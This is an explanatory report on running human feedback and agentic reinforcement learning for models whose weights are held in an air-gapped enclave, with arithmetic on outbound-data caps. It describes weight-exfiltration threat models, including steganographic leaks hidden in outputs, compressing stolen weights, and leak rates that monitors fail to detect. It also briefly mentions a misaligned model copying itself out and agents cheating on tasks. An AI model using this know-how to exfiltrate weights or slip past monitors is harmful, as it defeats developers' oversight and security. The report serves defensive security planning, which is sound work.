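# Human Feedback and Agentic Reinforcement Learning When Model Weights Are Held in a Secure Enclave

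## Post-training loops and the enclave they have to cross

Developers build a large language model in two broad stages. In pre-training, a neural network reads a very large body of text and learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). Post-training is everything the developer does after that to turn the predictor into a useful assistant or agent. Much of it relies on loops in which data leaves the machines that hold the model, people or other computers act on it, and a result comes back into training. For example, a rater reads two answers and picks the better one, or a separate server runs code that the model has written and sends back the error messages.

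Security specialists have proposed keeping the most capable models in weight enclaves. A weight enclave is an isolated part of a network, in one facility, that holds the model's weights and the systems that need direct access to them. Very little data may leave it. Post-training loops depend on the traffic this restricts, so a developer who builds an enclave has to decide what happens to each loop. No public source shows a frontier developer (one of the few companies building the most capable models) running all its post-training this way. The evidence is a draft standard, developers' accounts of how they train today, and arithmetic that connects the two.

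### What a thief would get, and how big it is

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, stored as very large matrices. A computer needs direct access to them to process an input and produce an answer, as Anthropic explains in a paper on confidential inference. Every answer or command a model writes therefore originates on a machine with access to the weights and must be sent from there to any rater or web server that needs it.

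Model weights are worth stealing because training a model is expensive and running it is cheap. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), a report from the policy research organisation, cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, against less than half a cent per thousand tokens to run a model. A thief who has the weights avoids the training costs, data collection and research, but still needs hardware and the model's architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights, adds that anyone who holds the weights can remove the safety training, and that the original developer loses control over who uses the model and for what.

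The size of the weights also helps a developer defend them. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot whose weights anyone can download, has 2.8 trillion parameters and takes up 1.56 terabytes (Willison 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). A thousand-word answer takes about 6 kilobytes, so an attacker would need about 260 million of them to disguise a file of that size as ordinary text. Sending the file would take about three and a half hours at one gigabit per second, and about 144 days at a thousandth of that speed. A developer who physically limits outgoing traffic to a low rate gains time to notice a theft, or makes it too slow to be worth trying, without having to know how the attacker got in.

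The experts whom RAND interviewed disagreed sharply about limits on output rate. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very damaging to it. The limits also protect only what is too large to leak quickly. A valuable training method may fit in a few lines of code, and according to RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to give some methods away. A rival can also train an imitation on a model's outputs, a practice known as distillation, without access to the weights.

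### How post-training works

Pre-training produces a base model, which continues text rather than replying to it. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) gives the example of a base model that, when asked "What is the capital of France?", produces more quiz questions, about Germany and Italy, because quiz questions usually follow one another in its training text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides post-training into supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

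Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate demonstrations, each of which pairs an instruction with a good response. The developer can write or buy the demonstrations beforehand and bring them into the enclave, so little data has to leave.

Preference tuning starts from preference labels. A preference label is a rater's judgment of which of two or more outputs is better. People label slowly, so in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) the developer uses the labels to train a reward model, a second network that gives any output a numerical score. In the usual formulation, the Bradley–Terry model, the scores r(A) and r(B) of two answers to the same prompt imply a probability that a rater prefers A:

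P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give a probability of 50 per cent, and a two-point lead gives about 88 per cent. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the labels. The reward model can then score any number of new outputs without human involvement, and reinforcement learning trains the language model to produce outputs that score well. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains, a simpler variant called direct preference optimization drops the reward model and trains the language model directly on the labels, so it still needs them.

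When a program can check the result, the developer needs neither raters nor a reward model. The model makes several complete attempts at a task, called rollouts. The program checks whether the answer matches or the code passes, and the update makes the actions in the better attempts more likely. Rollouts should be on-policy, meaning that they come from the current model or a nearly identical one. They also have to differ in quality. Verma describes a run in which the reward stayed at zero for 156 steps because every attempt failed, leaving nothing to reinforce.

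This is now the main approach for reasoning models and agents, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes its spread to tasks with no exact check, where the reward comes from grading each output against a written rubric. When a model does the grading, this is a form of AI feedback, which means labels or scores that come from a model instead of a person.

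Agentic reinforcement learning, or agentic RL, applies the same idea to work with tools. The model takes many steps, such as running a command, reading the output and trying again, before it receives a score. It works in an environment, which consists of a task, tools, a starting state and a scoring rule. Its commands run in a sandbox, an isolated container or virtual machine. Verma used this method to train a 4-billion-parameter search agent, which learned when to search again and when to stop. *Reinforcement Learning Optimization for Large-Scale Learning* (2025), a paper on a training library, lists slow environments and the difficulty of getting a reward from actions among the obstacles to this kind of training. Delays matter because, by Verma's account, rollouts (the model's attempts at tasks) use far more resources at scale than updating the weights does.

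Developers also repeat these stages. Verma recounts the published recipe for DeepSeek-R1, an influential Chinese reasoning model: a small round of fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning, then more fine-tuning on the model's own best outputs, then reinforcement learning again. An enclave would have to handle these loops throughout a model's development, so a single supervised export at the end would not be enough.

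### Where data leaves and returns

The human feedback loop, with raters outside the machines that hold the weights, runs like this:

1. The current model writes two or more answers to each of a set of prompts.
2. **Out:** the prompts and answers travel to the raters, who may work for an outside vendor.
3. Each rater reads the answers and records which is better.
4. **Back:** the preference labels return.
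5. The developer trains a reward model on the labels.
6. The language model writes fresh answers, the reward model scores them, and the training system adjusts the weights. This step repeats many times, and nothing needs to leave.
7. Once the model's outputs have drifted too far from those the raters judged, the developer goes back to step 1.

In agentic RL the crossings fall in the middle of the model's work:

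1. The training system gives the current model a task and prepares the environment.
2. The model writes an action, for example a shell command or a search query.
3. **Out:** the action travels to a sandbox, website or service.
4. **Back:** the result returns, and the model reads it.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the model finishes or reaches a limit.
6. **Back:** a scoring program, which may have to inspect the final state of the sandbox, returns a score.
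7. The training system compares the rollouts and adjusts the weights.

Human feedback crosses the enclave boundary in batches, and training can continue on existing labels while new ones are in transit. But an agent's rollout has to stop after each action until the response arrives. An agent's output is also harder to check. Raters need readable text, which a developer can format, shorten and check before release, but an agent must be free to write whatever command the task requires, so a checker can enforce far fewer restrictions.

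### The SL5 draft and its two layers

The most detailed public proposal for an enclave of this sort is labeled SL5, for Security Level 5. The label comes from RAND's 2024 study, which defined five levels by the kind of attacker a system should withstand. The study drew on interviews with 32 experts and a list of 38 ways to attack a model's weights.

| Level | Attacker |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random |
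| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts of moderate effort |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the very strongest of those institutions |

RAND defines a system at any of the first four security levels as one that can "likely" thwart its attackers, but SL5 requires only that one could plausibly claim the system can thwart most operations by attackers of that class. In 2024 RAND judged SL5 out of reach, and a few of its experts doubted that any system could seriously hinder such an attacker. In May 2025 Thiergart estimated informally that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3.

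*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) sets out requirements for SL5. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025 that works with security staff from frontier developers, government specialists and data centre operators. The group's goal is that by 2028 or 2029, developers will be able to implement SL5 within six months of deciding to.

The document is version 0.1, a preliminary draft from March 2026 that binds no developer. It covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips, and is expected to change substantially. It leaves open some questions that matter a great deal for post-training, including how much data an enclave may release.

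Their threat model is an operation of about 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, working for years with up to $1 billion and a state's infrastructure. The defender they mainly have in mind is a company close to fully automating its own AI research. At that point, they argue, a model creates more value through internal research than through serving customers, which helps explain why they are willing to consider cutting it off from the internet. The assets to protect include the weights, the research and software behind them, the inputs (which an attacker could poison) and the outputs (which an attacker could distil from). They also count a misaligned model that tries to copy itself out as a kind of insider, though this version contains no measures specific to that threat.

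The architecture has two layers. The outer layer is the SL5 Network, the secured network that surrounds the inner one. It is air-gapped, so it has no network connection to anything outside it, including the internet, rating vendors and commercial services. It can span several sites, including offices in a city such as San Francisco, connected by encrypted links. Outside data may enter only through a staging area, where it is held for screening.

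Weight enclaves sit within this network. Training, fine-tuning, inference (running the model to get outputs) and research on the model's internals take place inside them because these activities need direct access to the weights. Each enclave occupies a single facility and has no direct network cable to any other enclave, and hardware limits how fast data can leave. Work that does not need the weights stays in the surrounding network, as do lower-risk models.

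*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes a much milder arrangement in which data centres routinely exchange data with external systems. It mentions rate-limited gateways as an extra for some high-security sites. A developer could adopt a capped enclave without the outer air gap, which would keep much of the protection against bulk theft of the weights but lose much of the protection for outputs.

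The cap works only if the protected models are substantially larger than the outputs that need to cross the boundary, an assumption Thiergart and colleagues state openly. They write that the developer needs other controls where this assumption fails. It clearly holds for a researcher who reads a few hundred answers a day, but someone has to calculate whether it holds for thousands of agents that send out commands around the clock.

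### Two meanings of "inside"

Because there are two boundaries, "moving a loop inside" could mean putting the raters or the sandbox in the weight enclave, or only in the secured network around it.

| Where the other half of the loop runs | Boundaries that data crosses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Weight enclave | None | A reward model scores answers on neighbouring machines |
| Surrounding secured network | The enclave's | An employee in a secured office rates answers |
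| Outside | The enclave's and the outer network's | A vendor's staff rate answers; an agent queries a live website |

Moving this work into the surrounding network keeps outsiders from obtaining the model's outputs and using them for distillation. It does not reduce the traffic that leaves the enclave, and every answer and command still counts against the cap. An attacker who hid pieces of the weights in that traffic would get them into the surrounding network but would then need a second way out, past the air gap.

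Moving part of the loop into the enclave uses none of the cap, but it puts more equipment, software or people next to the weights, where only tested and signed code may run. A sandbox conflicts with that rule because it executes code that a model wrote seconds ago. For research experiments that models write and run, Thiergart and colleagues use confined environments in the surrounding network, outside the enclaves. They are describing automated research, not training environments, but a training sandbox raises the same problem and would presumably go in the same place.

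### Four options for each loop

A developer can *move* a loop by placing the people or machines at its far end inside one of the two boundaries. Anyone planning to do this has to specify which boundary.

A developer can *bound* a loop by giving each transfer across the enclave boundary a fixed format, a maximum size and a check before release. Thiergart and colleagues suggest steps in this direction, such as removing the model's intermediate reasoning from a response before it leaves the enclave. A rater's label, such as "A is better", is tiny and easy to check, but the two answers the rater had to read are larger, and they travel out of the enclave, as stolen weights would.

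A developer can *replace* a loop with one that doesn't cross the enclave boundary, or whose crossing is less sensitive. AI feedback can replace a human rater, and a stored copy of a website can replace the live site. A weaker model outside the enclave can carry out a plan written by the protected model, which keeps the detailed traffic out of the enclave. Replacement changes what the model learns from, so the developer has to consider whether the model still learns the same thing.

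Or a developer can *accept* the risk and leave the loop open, perhaps for a less capable model, for a short period, or for a task that can't be supplied any other way. The SL5 draft limits this option, because a live connection to an outside service breaks the air gap however little data it carries. A developer who keeps such a connection for a protected model is no longer following the draft.

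## How much each loop sends out, and how long it can wait

To choose among these options, a developer needs to know how much data each loop sends out of the enclave and how long training can continue without the result. The data counts against an outbound budget, the total amount that may leave an enclave over a stated period, set in relation to the size of the weights. If the weights are 2 terabytes and the budget is 1 terabyte a year, an attacker needs at least two years to send out a full uncompressed copy, however many of the enclave's computers they control.

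### Where the budget comes from

Greenblatt argued for such a limit in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a 2024 post from the AI safety research group Redwood Research. A data centre that serves a model has to send out the text the model generates, so a limit is practical only if that text is not vastly larger than the weights. Greenblatt starts from the rule of thumb that efficient pre-training uses about 20 tokens of text for each parameter. If a developer's best model generated far more text than it was trained on, the developer would probably have done better to spend more on training. The number of tokens a model generates over its lifetime may therefore be roughly similar to its number of parameters.

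The post describes a hypothetical future model with 100 terabytes of weights that writes a short book for every person on Earth, or 800 trillion tokens in total. At an optimistic compression rate of 0.1 bit per token, the books would take up 10 terabytes, a tenth of the size of the weights. At 1 bit per token, they would be as large as the weights. A small experiment reported in the post got below 1 bit per token.

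Greenblatt, who disclaims any expertise in security, saw about a 25 per cent chance that upload limits can cheaply force attackers to break in physically, and about a 60 per cent chance that, with some real effort, they are at least a useful line of defence. The main doubt was the ratio of tokens to parameters, which depends on figures that developers keep private. Post-training adds to that doubt because the estimate covers text written for users. Agentic RL makes a model write enormous amounts before it has any users, and a rule of thumb about pre-training can't be used to estimate how much.

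At least one developer already limits outgoing traffic, or egress, from the environments that hold its weights. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* reported "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" on those environments.

The SL5 draft goes further. In control SC-7(10), Thiergart and colleagues require hardware that physically limits the outbound rate, so that the limit holds even if every other defence fails and nobody notices the attack. Transfers too large for that limit have to leave on encrypted physical media. They also suggest accounting for the bandwidth used and monitoring for hidden data. The draft leaves developers to choose a limit that makes theft infeasible "within acceptable time scales", and the appendix lists the specific thresholds as an open question.

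### Calculating the time to leak the weights

A developer can choose a limit by working backwards from this formula:

time to leak the weights = size of the weights in bits / (outbound rate × share of it an attacker can use)

Two terabytes is 16 trillion bits. For a theft to take at least a year even if an attacker can use the entire connection, the developer has to cap the connection at about 0.5 megabits per second, far slower than ordinary home broadband. If checks on the traffic restrict the attacker to 1 per cent of it, the theft would take about a century under the same cap.

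*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of this formula that also allows for compressing the weights before sending them. It models an attacker who smuggles out a 1.8-trillion-parameter model through 200,000 customer accounts, each receiving ten pages of text a day, with a tenth of the text usable. The theft takes 6,000 days with uncompressed weights and about 190 days if the attacker first compresses them 32-fold. If the chance of detection is 0.1 per cent each day, as the paper assumes, the longer attack has about a 0.2 per cent chance of finishing unnoticed, and the shorter one about 83 per cent. Slowing the leak therefore both delays the thief and gives the defender more days to detect the theft.

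The rate in the formula is the cap, which may be well above the average traffic. Training traffic comes in bursts, when thousands of agents act at once, and a cap high enough for the bursts leaves spare capacity the rest of the time. An attacker could use that capacity to send data out without displacing real work. Keeping a running total and checking it against the budget each day or week would limit how much an attacker could send this way.

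### An illustrative example

No frontier developer publishes the figures needed to calculate this for a real model, so the numbers below are illustrative. They assume 2 terabytes of weights and 4 bytes of plain text per token.

Suppose raters make 100,000 comparisons a week, each between two answers of 1,000 tokens. The answers come to 200 million tokens a week, or 0.8 gigabytes. At that rate, the loop would take 2,500 weeks, or about 48 years, to send out as much data as the weights contain. The prompts add little or nothing, because a developer can keep copies of them outside the enclave and send only an identifier with each pair of answers.

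Suppose an agentic RL run has 8,192 rollouts per training step, each with 50 actions of 200 tokens. That is about 82 million tokens, or 0.33 gigabytes, per step. After two and a half steps, the run has sent out as much data as a week of rating. A run of 1,000 steps sends out 328 gigabytes, so about six such runs send out as much data as the weights contain. The results of the actions may be much larger than the commands, but they are inbound and don't count against the outbound budget.

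If each step takes ten minutes, the run needs an average of 4.4 megabits per second, almost nine times the cap that protects the weights for a year in the worst case. The rating loop needs about 2 per cent of that cap. On these assumptions, rating text easily meets Thiergart and colleagues' condition that the weights far exceed the required outputs, but agentic RL fails it unless the developer reduces the traffic or makes it harder to misuse.

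### Changing the assumptions

The example counts only the commands. A reasoning model may write far more text before each action. If 2,000 tokens of reasoning left the enclave with every command, the run would send out 3.6 terabytes, almost twice the size of the weights. The reasoning isn't needed to run the commands, so keeping it inside the enclave, as the SL5 draft suggests, cuts the traffic by a factor of eleven without reducing training quality.

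Packaging can have an even larger effect on how much data is sent out. Commercial services often send a model's answer one token at a time so that the user can watch it appear. Each token travels in a wrapper of about 200 bytes, according to *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026). A training run that used this format would send out more than 16 terabytes. If it sent each command in a single wrapper instead, the wrappers would add only about a quarter to the size of the text.

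Developers can also compress the text by running the same small language model on both sides of the boundary. The model predicts each next token, and the sender transmits only enough information to correct the predictions, so predictable text takes almost no data to send. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) compressed chatbot conversations to 18 per cent of their encoded size with an off-the-shelf model and to 9 or 10 per cent with versions tuned to particular topics. Tuning helped most with conversations about code and technical subjects, which went from 28 to 10 per cent. Their baseline is already more compact than plain text, so 10 per cent is roughly 1.5 bits per token, compared with 32 bits in the example.

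At 1.5 bits per token, the agentic run sends out about 15 gigabytes instead of 328. That averages 0.2 megabits per second, which fits under the one-year cap. But the two copies of the small model must produce exactly the same predictions, because tiny numerical differences between machines can make the message undecodable. The saving improves security only if the developer lowers the cap to match.

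In the same study, messages became smaller when the wording was allowed to change. Asking the model to rewrite its answer briefly cut the size to between 3 and 4 per cent. In the most extreme scheme, a weak model outside asks a strong model ten yes-or-no questions and then writes the answer itself, so the strong model sends out only ten bits. These methods may suit customers who just want a correct answer, but they are a poor fit for post-training, because a rater would be judging a rewritten answer or one from a different model, and a shell command has to arrive exactly as written. Even for customers, the ten-bit scheme helps little on hard problems. It was tested on questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult academic benchmark, that the strong model could answer and the weak one could not. The weak model got 7.9 per cent right with the strong model's help and 6.5 per cent when it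 answered its own questions.

Human feedback on images and video sends out much more data than feedback on text. Brown and colleagues estimate that a compressed image takes up 1.5 megabytes, as much as 375,000 tokens of text. Comparing 100,000 pairs of images a week would send out 300 gigabytes weekly, and the total would match the size of the weights in under seven weeks. With the same number of pairs of ten-second video clips each week, at their figure of 5 megabits per second, it would do so in under two weeks.

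Brown and colleagues report that an attacker could also compress the weights, shrinking them by a factor of 16 to 100. A thief can compress further than normal because the copy doesn't have to run efficiently, and the thief can repair the damage later with more training. The team cut a model with 1.5 billion parameters from the usual 16 bits per parameter to roughly one, then retrained it on a billion tokens. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell only from 56.5 to 54.9.

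The higher figures are less certain. A model with 7 billion parameters, compressed less but retrained on far fewer tokens, fell from 70.5 to 61.2. The evidence for compression of 100-fold or more comes from comparing a larger model's compressed weights with the originals, without fully testing what the model could still do. Some models also have less room for compression because their published weights are already compact. Kimi K3's use only about 4.5 bits per parameter, so reducing them to one bit would shrink them by a factor of four or five.

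Still, a cautious developer should plan for 16-fold compression, which turns 2 terabytes into 125 gigabytes. The original agentic run would send out that much in fewer than 400 steps. If the developer also compresses the outputs, sending that much takes about eight runs, close to the six in the original example, where nothing was compressed.

### How much of the traffic an attacker can use

All these figures are calculated as if the attacker could use every outgoing bit. In practice, an attacker who replaced the model's answers with pieces of the weights would be noticed, because raters and sandboxes would receive gibberish. The important figure is the covert capacity, the number of bits an attacker could hide in traffic that looks legitimate. Developers can limit it by checking that the model wrote what left the enclave.

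*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) proposes a way to check whether someone is hiding weights in a model's output. A language model chooses each token partly at random, using numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. If the developer logs the seed, a separate trusted computer can later run the model on the same prompt and should usually get the same tokens. Small rounding differences between machines occasionally change a token, so the checker has to tolerate some mismatches, and an attacker can hide only as much data as that tolerance allows.

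The checking method was tested on four open models. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, a 30-billion-parameter model, it left less than 0.5 per cent of the channel's capacity usable to an attacker, which slows a theft by a factor of more than 200. With 1,000 gigabytes of outgoing traffic a day, stealing a 1-terabyte model would take over 200 days instead of about one. The 0.5 per cent figure is an upper limit that counts every token the checker would accept, and real attacks are expected to achieve less. It holds only if the checking computer and the logs are secure, the attacker can't predict which outputs the developer will check, and no information leaks by other routes, such as the timing of messages.

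Cankaya and colleagues convert the result to about 0.1 bit per token and apply it to a cluster of 200,000 AI chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second. The hidden channel then carries about 40 megabits per second, enough to send out a 1-terabyte model in under three days. They call this a worst case, in which every chip is busy and the attacker controls all the output. The time is much shorter than the 200-day figure because the cluster produces well over 100 times as much text per day. Checking outputs reduces the share an attacker can use, but the amount leaked still depends on total volume, so a developer also needs the cap.

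In the illustrative example, 0.1 bit per token leaves room for about 1 gigabyte of hidden data in each agentic run. An attacker would need almost 2,000 runs to take the weights, or about 120 after compressing them 16-fold. At one run a week, those 120 runs would take more than two years. The estimate applies to training only if the developer can repeat the model's work exactly. In reinforcement learning the weights change at every step, so the checker would need a copy of each version or would have to finish checking one batch before the next update.

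Better reproducibility would lower the figure further. Cankaya and colleagues point out that many systems already give identical results if the hardware, software and number of requests processed together stay the same. They add that the Chinese developer DeepSeek has released software that gives the same results however many requests are processed together, apparently with little loss of speed.

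Results from October 2026 are more mixed. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) presents a monitor that adds up weak evidence across many responses while keeping the chance of ever raising a false alarm below 1 per cent. The paper tests it on simulated leaks from four open models. When the attacker did not know the seed and leaked between 0.10 and 0.18 bits per token, the monitor caught every attack, typically within 6 to 14 responses. An attacker who knew the seed and leaked more slowly was much harder to catch. The table shows how often the monitor raised an alarm within 250 responses at each of the three rates tested.

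| Model | Slowest leak | Middle | Fastest leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0% at 0.007 bits per token | 46% at 0.018 | 100% at 0.036 |
| Qwen3-32B | 6% at 0.010 | 100% at 0.026 | 100% at 0.047 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0% at 0.010 | 0% at 0.024 | 2% at 0.046 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0% at 0.007 | 0% at 0.017 | 0% at 0.030 |

The monitor never raised a false alarm on honest traffic. It missed the most on the two models whose honest outputs varied most between machines, so a developer can't assume that a result for one model holds for another. The monitor also has to be calibrated on honest traffic for a given model, set of prompts and computer system, and it may need recalibrating when any of them changes. In post-training, the model changes constantly. But a training run also produces far more than 250 responses, which gives a monitor much more evidence.

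These slow leaks are tolerable when the concern is theft of the weights. An attacker in the illustrative example would need about 6,500 agentic runs to send out 2 terabytes at 0.03 bits per token, the fastest rate that went entirely undetected.

### How long each loop can wait

Preference labels can wait for days because training continues on the existing ones. A developer could even carry the answers out on an encrypted drive once a day, as the SL5 draft requires for transfers above the cap.

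An agent usually needs its tool results within seconds, and any delay at the boundary repeats with every action. In a rollout of 50 actions, a check that takes a tenth of a second adds 5 seconds, a ten-minute check adds more than eight hours, and a daily courier would make the rollout take 50 days.

Automatic checks can therefore fit into an agent's loop if they are fast. Cankaya and colleagues designed a gateway that releases messages on a fixed schedule so that their timing carries no information, which delays them by 10 to 100 milliseconds. Rerunning the model to verify its outputs needn't add any delay because it can happen afterwards, but by then the data has already left.

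Human review is impractical. A single training step in the example contains about 410,000 actions, and one person spending ten seconds on each would need more than 1,100 hours. Spending ten seconds on each of the 100,000 weekly comparisons would take about 280 hours a week, which is full-time work for seven people.

An extra minute at the boundary hardly matters when an agent starts a test suite or an experiment that runs for an hour. The computers can also work on other rollouts while one is waiting, so these totals overstate the effect of a delay, though delays still slow research.

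| Loop (illustrative figures) | Sent out | Equals 2 TB of weights after | Can wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating pairs of text answers | 0.8 GB a week | 2,500 weeks | Days |
| Rating pairs of images | 300 GB a week | Under 7 weeks | Days |
| Agentic RL, commands only | 328 GB per 1,000 steps | About 6 runs | Usually seconds |
| Agentic RL, compressed commands | 15 GB per 1,000 steps | About 130 runs | Usually seconds |
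| Agentic RL, commands and reasoning | 3.6 TB per 1,000 steps | About half a run | Usually seconds |
| Reward model inside the enclave | Nothing | Never | No crossing |

Rating text is the easiest loop to run under a cap on outbound data, because it sends out little data and leaves time to inspect it. Rating images sends out much more but can wait, so a drive carried out daily may suit it better than a network link. The drive bypasses the cap, so the developer has to count and check its contents just as carefully. Agentic RL sends out a lot of data and can't wait long, so the developer has to reduce its traffic or move the tools into the enclave.

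### What a volume cap leaves unprotected

A cap does almost nothing to protect a small secret. An encryption key may be only 256 bits long, so at 0.03 bits per token it would leak in about 8,500 tokens, and one rollout in the example has 10,000. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues also conclude from their results that a very low leak rate may make stealing the weights impractical but doesn't keep small secrets safe.

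The same is true of research ideas, because a description of a short training method would use a negligible share of any outbound data limit large enough to be useful.

A cap also doesn't stop a rival from imitating the model through distillation. The rating loop in the example releases 200 million tokens of the model's answers every week, or about 10 billion a year, and the agentic run releases 82 billion tokens of commands in 1,000 steps. Withholding the model's reasoning helps because it hides how the model arrived at each step, but compression doesn't, since whoever receives the text can decompress it. Apart from that, the developer has to rely on controlling who sees the outputs.

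Redwood Research raises the possibility that an attacker who has broken into the data centre could use the model there, without monitoring, and take away only the answers. Greenblatt considers this much less bad than losing the weights, since the developer may eventually notice and shut it down, but it could still cause serious harm. A few pages of answers would fit within any limit on outgoing data that allows training to continue.

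## What leaves and returns when outside people rate outputs

In the illustrative example, rating text takes up about 2 per cent of the cap that protects the weights, so a developer can send it out and stay well under the cap. The harder problem is that each batch shows an unreleased model's answers, and the developer's rules for judging them, to people who work for another company.

### One batch, from prompts to labels

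A batch starts with a choice of prompts, which usually reflects what the developer wants to improve. OpenAI's InstructGPT project took most of its prompts from text customers had typed into a trial interface, and filtered personal information out of the training prompts (Ouyang et al., *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). Using customers' text can also cause legal trouble. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* covers a proposed class action in which two ChatGPT users allege that outside companies review conversations without users' consent.

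The model then writes several answers to each prompt. InstructGPT's raters ranked four to nine answers per prompt, because ranking nine yields 36 pairwise comparisons and the rater reads the prompt only once. Raters for Llama 2, a 2023 model from Meta, compared two answers. Meta drew these from different versions of the model so that they would not be too alike.

The developer loads the prompts and answers onto a rating platform, often the vendor's own, with instructions that explain what counts as a good answer. Raters may record more than which answer they prefer. InstructGPT's raters also scored each answer from 1 to 7 and marked specific faults, such as ignoring the instruction or making up facts. Meta's raters recorded how much better the preferred answer was.

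The vendor then checks the quality of the ratings. It may give the same item to several raters, slip in items whose correct label it already knows, or have a senior rater review a sample. Careful raters can still disagree; InstructGPT's raters agreed with one another only about 73 per cent of the time. The checks make the labels more reliable, but more people read each output. If three people rate an answer and a fourth reviews their work, the developer has to trust all four.

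Raters then return their labels, which the developer matches to its own records and uses to train the reward model. Even a completed form with comments might be only a few hundred bytes. Raters can deliberately send misleading labels, so the developer has to check the labels it receives as well as the material it sends out.

Unless the developer arranges otherwise, the vendor keeps a copy of all the prompts, answers and labels. Together these make up a finished preference dataset. A rival who obtained it could use it for preference tuning without paying raters.

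### What each part of a record reveals

| Part of the record | Typical contents | What a reader could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | A question or task, perhaps with earlier turns of a conversation | Which skills the developer is working on; users' private information |
| Outputs | Two or more answers, sometimes with reasoning or tool use | How capable the unreleased model is and where it fails; text for training an imitation |
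| Instructions to raters | Definitions of a good answer, worked examples, rules for hard cases | How the developer wants the model to behave, and part of how it trains the model |
| Metadata | Model version, sampling settings, project name, dates | How many versions exist, how often they change, perhaps when a release is near |
| Label | A choice or score, with comments | Which outputs to imitate and which to avoid |

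The metadata is the easiest part to protect because raters hardly need it. A developer can give each record a random identifier. The table that links these identifiers to model versions can stay inside the enclave. The developer can also sometimes replace real users' prompts with invented ones, but it can't withhold the outputs because raters have to read them.

The instructions may reveal the most for their size. A 40-page manual is only about 120 kilobytes of text, but it sets out what the developer wants across a whole project, while a single answer shows only how the model handled one question. Staff write the manual on ordinary office computers, so it never passes through the weight enclave, and a cap on the enclave's outgoing traffic does nothing to protect it.

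### Weekly batches in the early projects

Most published information about how many ratings developers collect, and how often, dates from 2022 and 2023. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT and used some 33,000 prompts to train its reward model. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., 2022) describes how Anthropic updated its models roughly weekly with fresh feedback.

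Meta also collected more than 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2 in weekly batches. Before each round of tuning, it gathered new labels on the latest version of the model to keep the reward model accurate (Touvron et al., *Llama 2*, 2023). At the reported average of about 800 tokens each, the comparisons total roughly 5 gigabytes of plain text, while the weights of the largest Llama 2 model take up about 140 gigabytes.

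A vendor that receives a batch every week sees outputs from the model as it improves. Someone who reads the batches for several months learns how fast the model is improving and at what, which a single stolen batch wouldn't show.

### From comparing answers to writing tasks

Human data has since become a much larger business. The leading American developers each spend about $1 billion a year on data annotation, according to *Foreign influence risks in the AI data annotation sector* (Hovde, 2025), a white paper from an advocacy group. *AI 数据公司凶猛* (Huxiu, 2026), a Chinese report on the industry, describes a shift from labeling data to producing tasks, environments and the programs that check results. Vendors now build sandboxes, recruit networks of experts and write scoring rules. A record of a user's actions can sell for 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (very roughly $140 to $420), and a complete record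 of someone doing a piece of work for about 10,000 yuan.

Some expert work suits an enclave better than the older practice of rating outputs, because a lawyer can write a task and a rubric without ever seeing the protected model's answers. The developer can then bring both in through the staging area. In September 2026 Mercor, an American company that hires experts to produce training data, published a guide to a project of this kind. Its specialists wrote 1,928 tasks for training Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. According to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026), the share of 480 separate tasks that the model solved at the first attempt rose from 16 to 27 per cent after the training.

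Someone still has to check whether the tasks are at the right level. The model learns nothing from a task it always fails, as in Verma's run, or from one it always solves. A vendor would like to test its tasks on the model, but the developer can run the tests inside the enclave instead and send back a success rate for each task. At one byte per task, the results for all 1,928 would take less than 2 kilobytes. The vendor could also learn from them what an unreleased model can and can't do, so a cautious developer might return only "too easy", "too hard" or "keep".

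Reviewing an agent's work exposes far more than rating a pair of answers. In the illustrative example, the commands in one rollout come to 10,000 tokens, five times as much text as a pair of answers, and including the reasoning brings the total to 110,000. A transcript can also reveal which tools the agent has, how the developer words its instructions, and how the training environment works. If the agent was doing the developer's own research, the transcript may contain unpublished code. The developer can expose less by sending only the finished product, such as a report or a code change, and the few steps it wants reviewed. But a reviewer who sees only the finished product may not notice that the agent cheated to get a good result.

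### Live rating needs a served model

In batch rating, the model writes its answers before the raters start work, so the developer can export them in a file, shut the connection and wait for the ratings. In live rating, a person talks to the model and judges its replies as they arrive, so the developer has to keep the model running and connected to the rater for the whole session.

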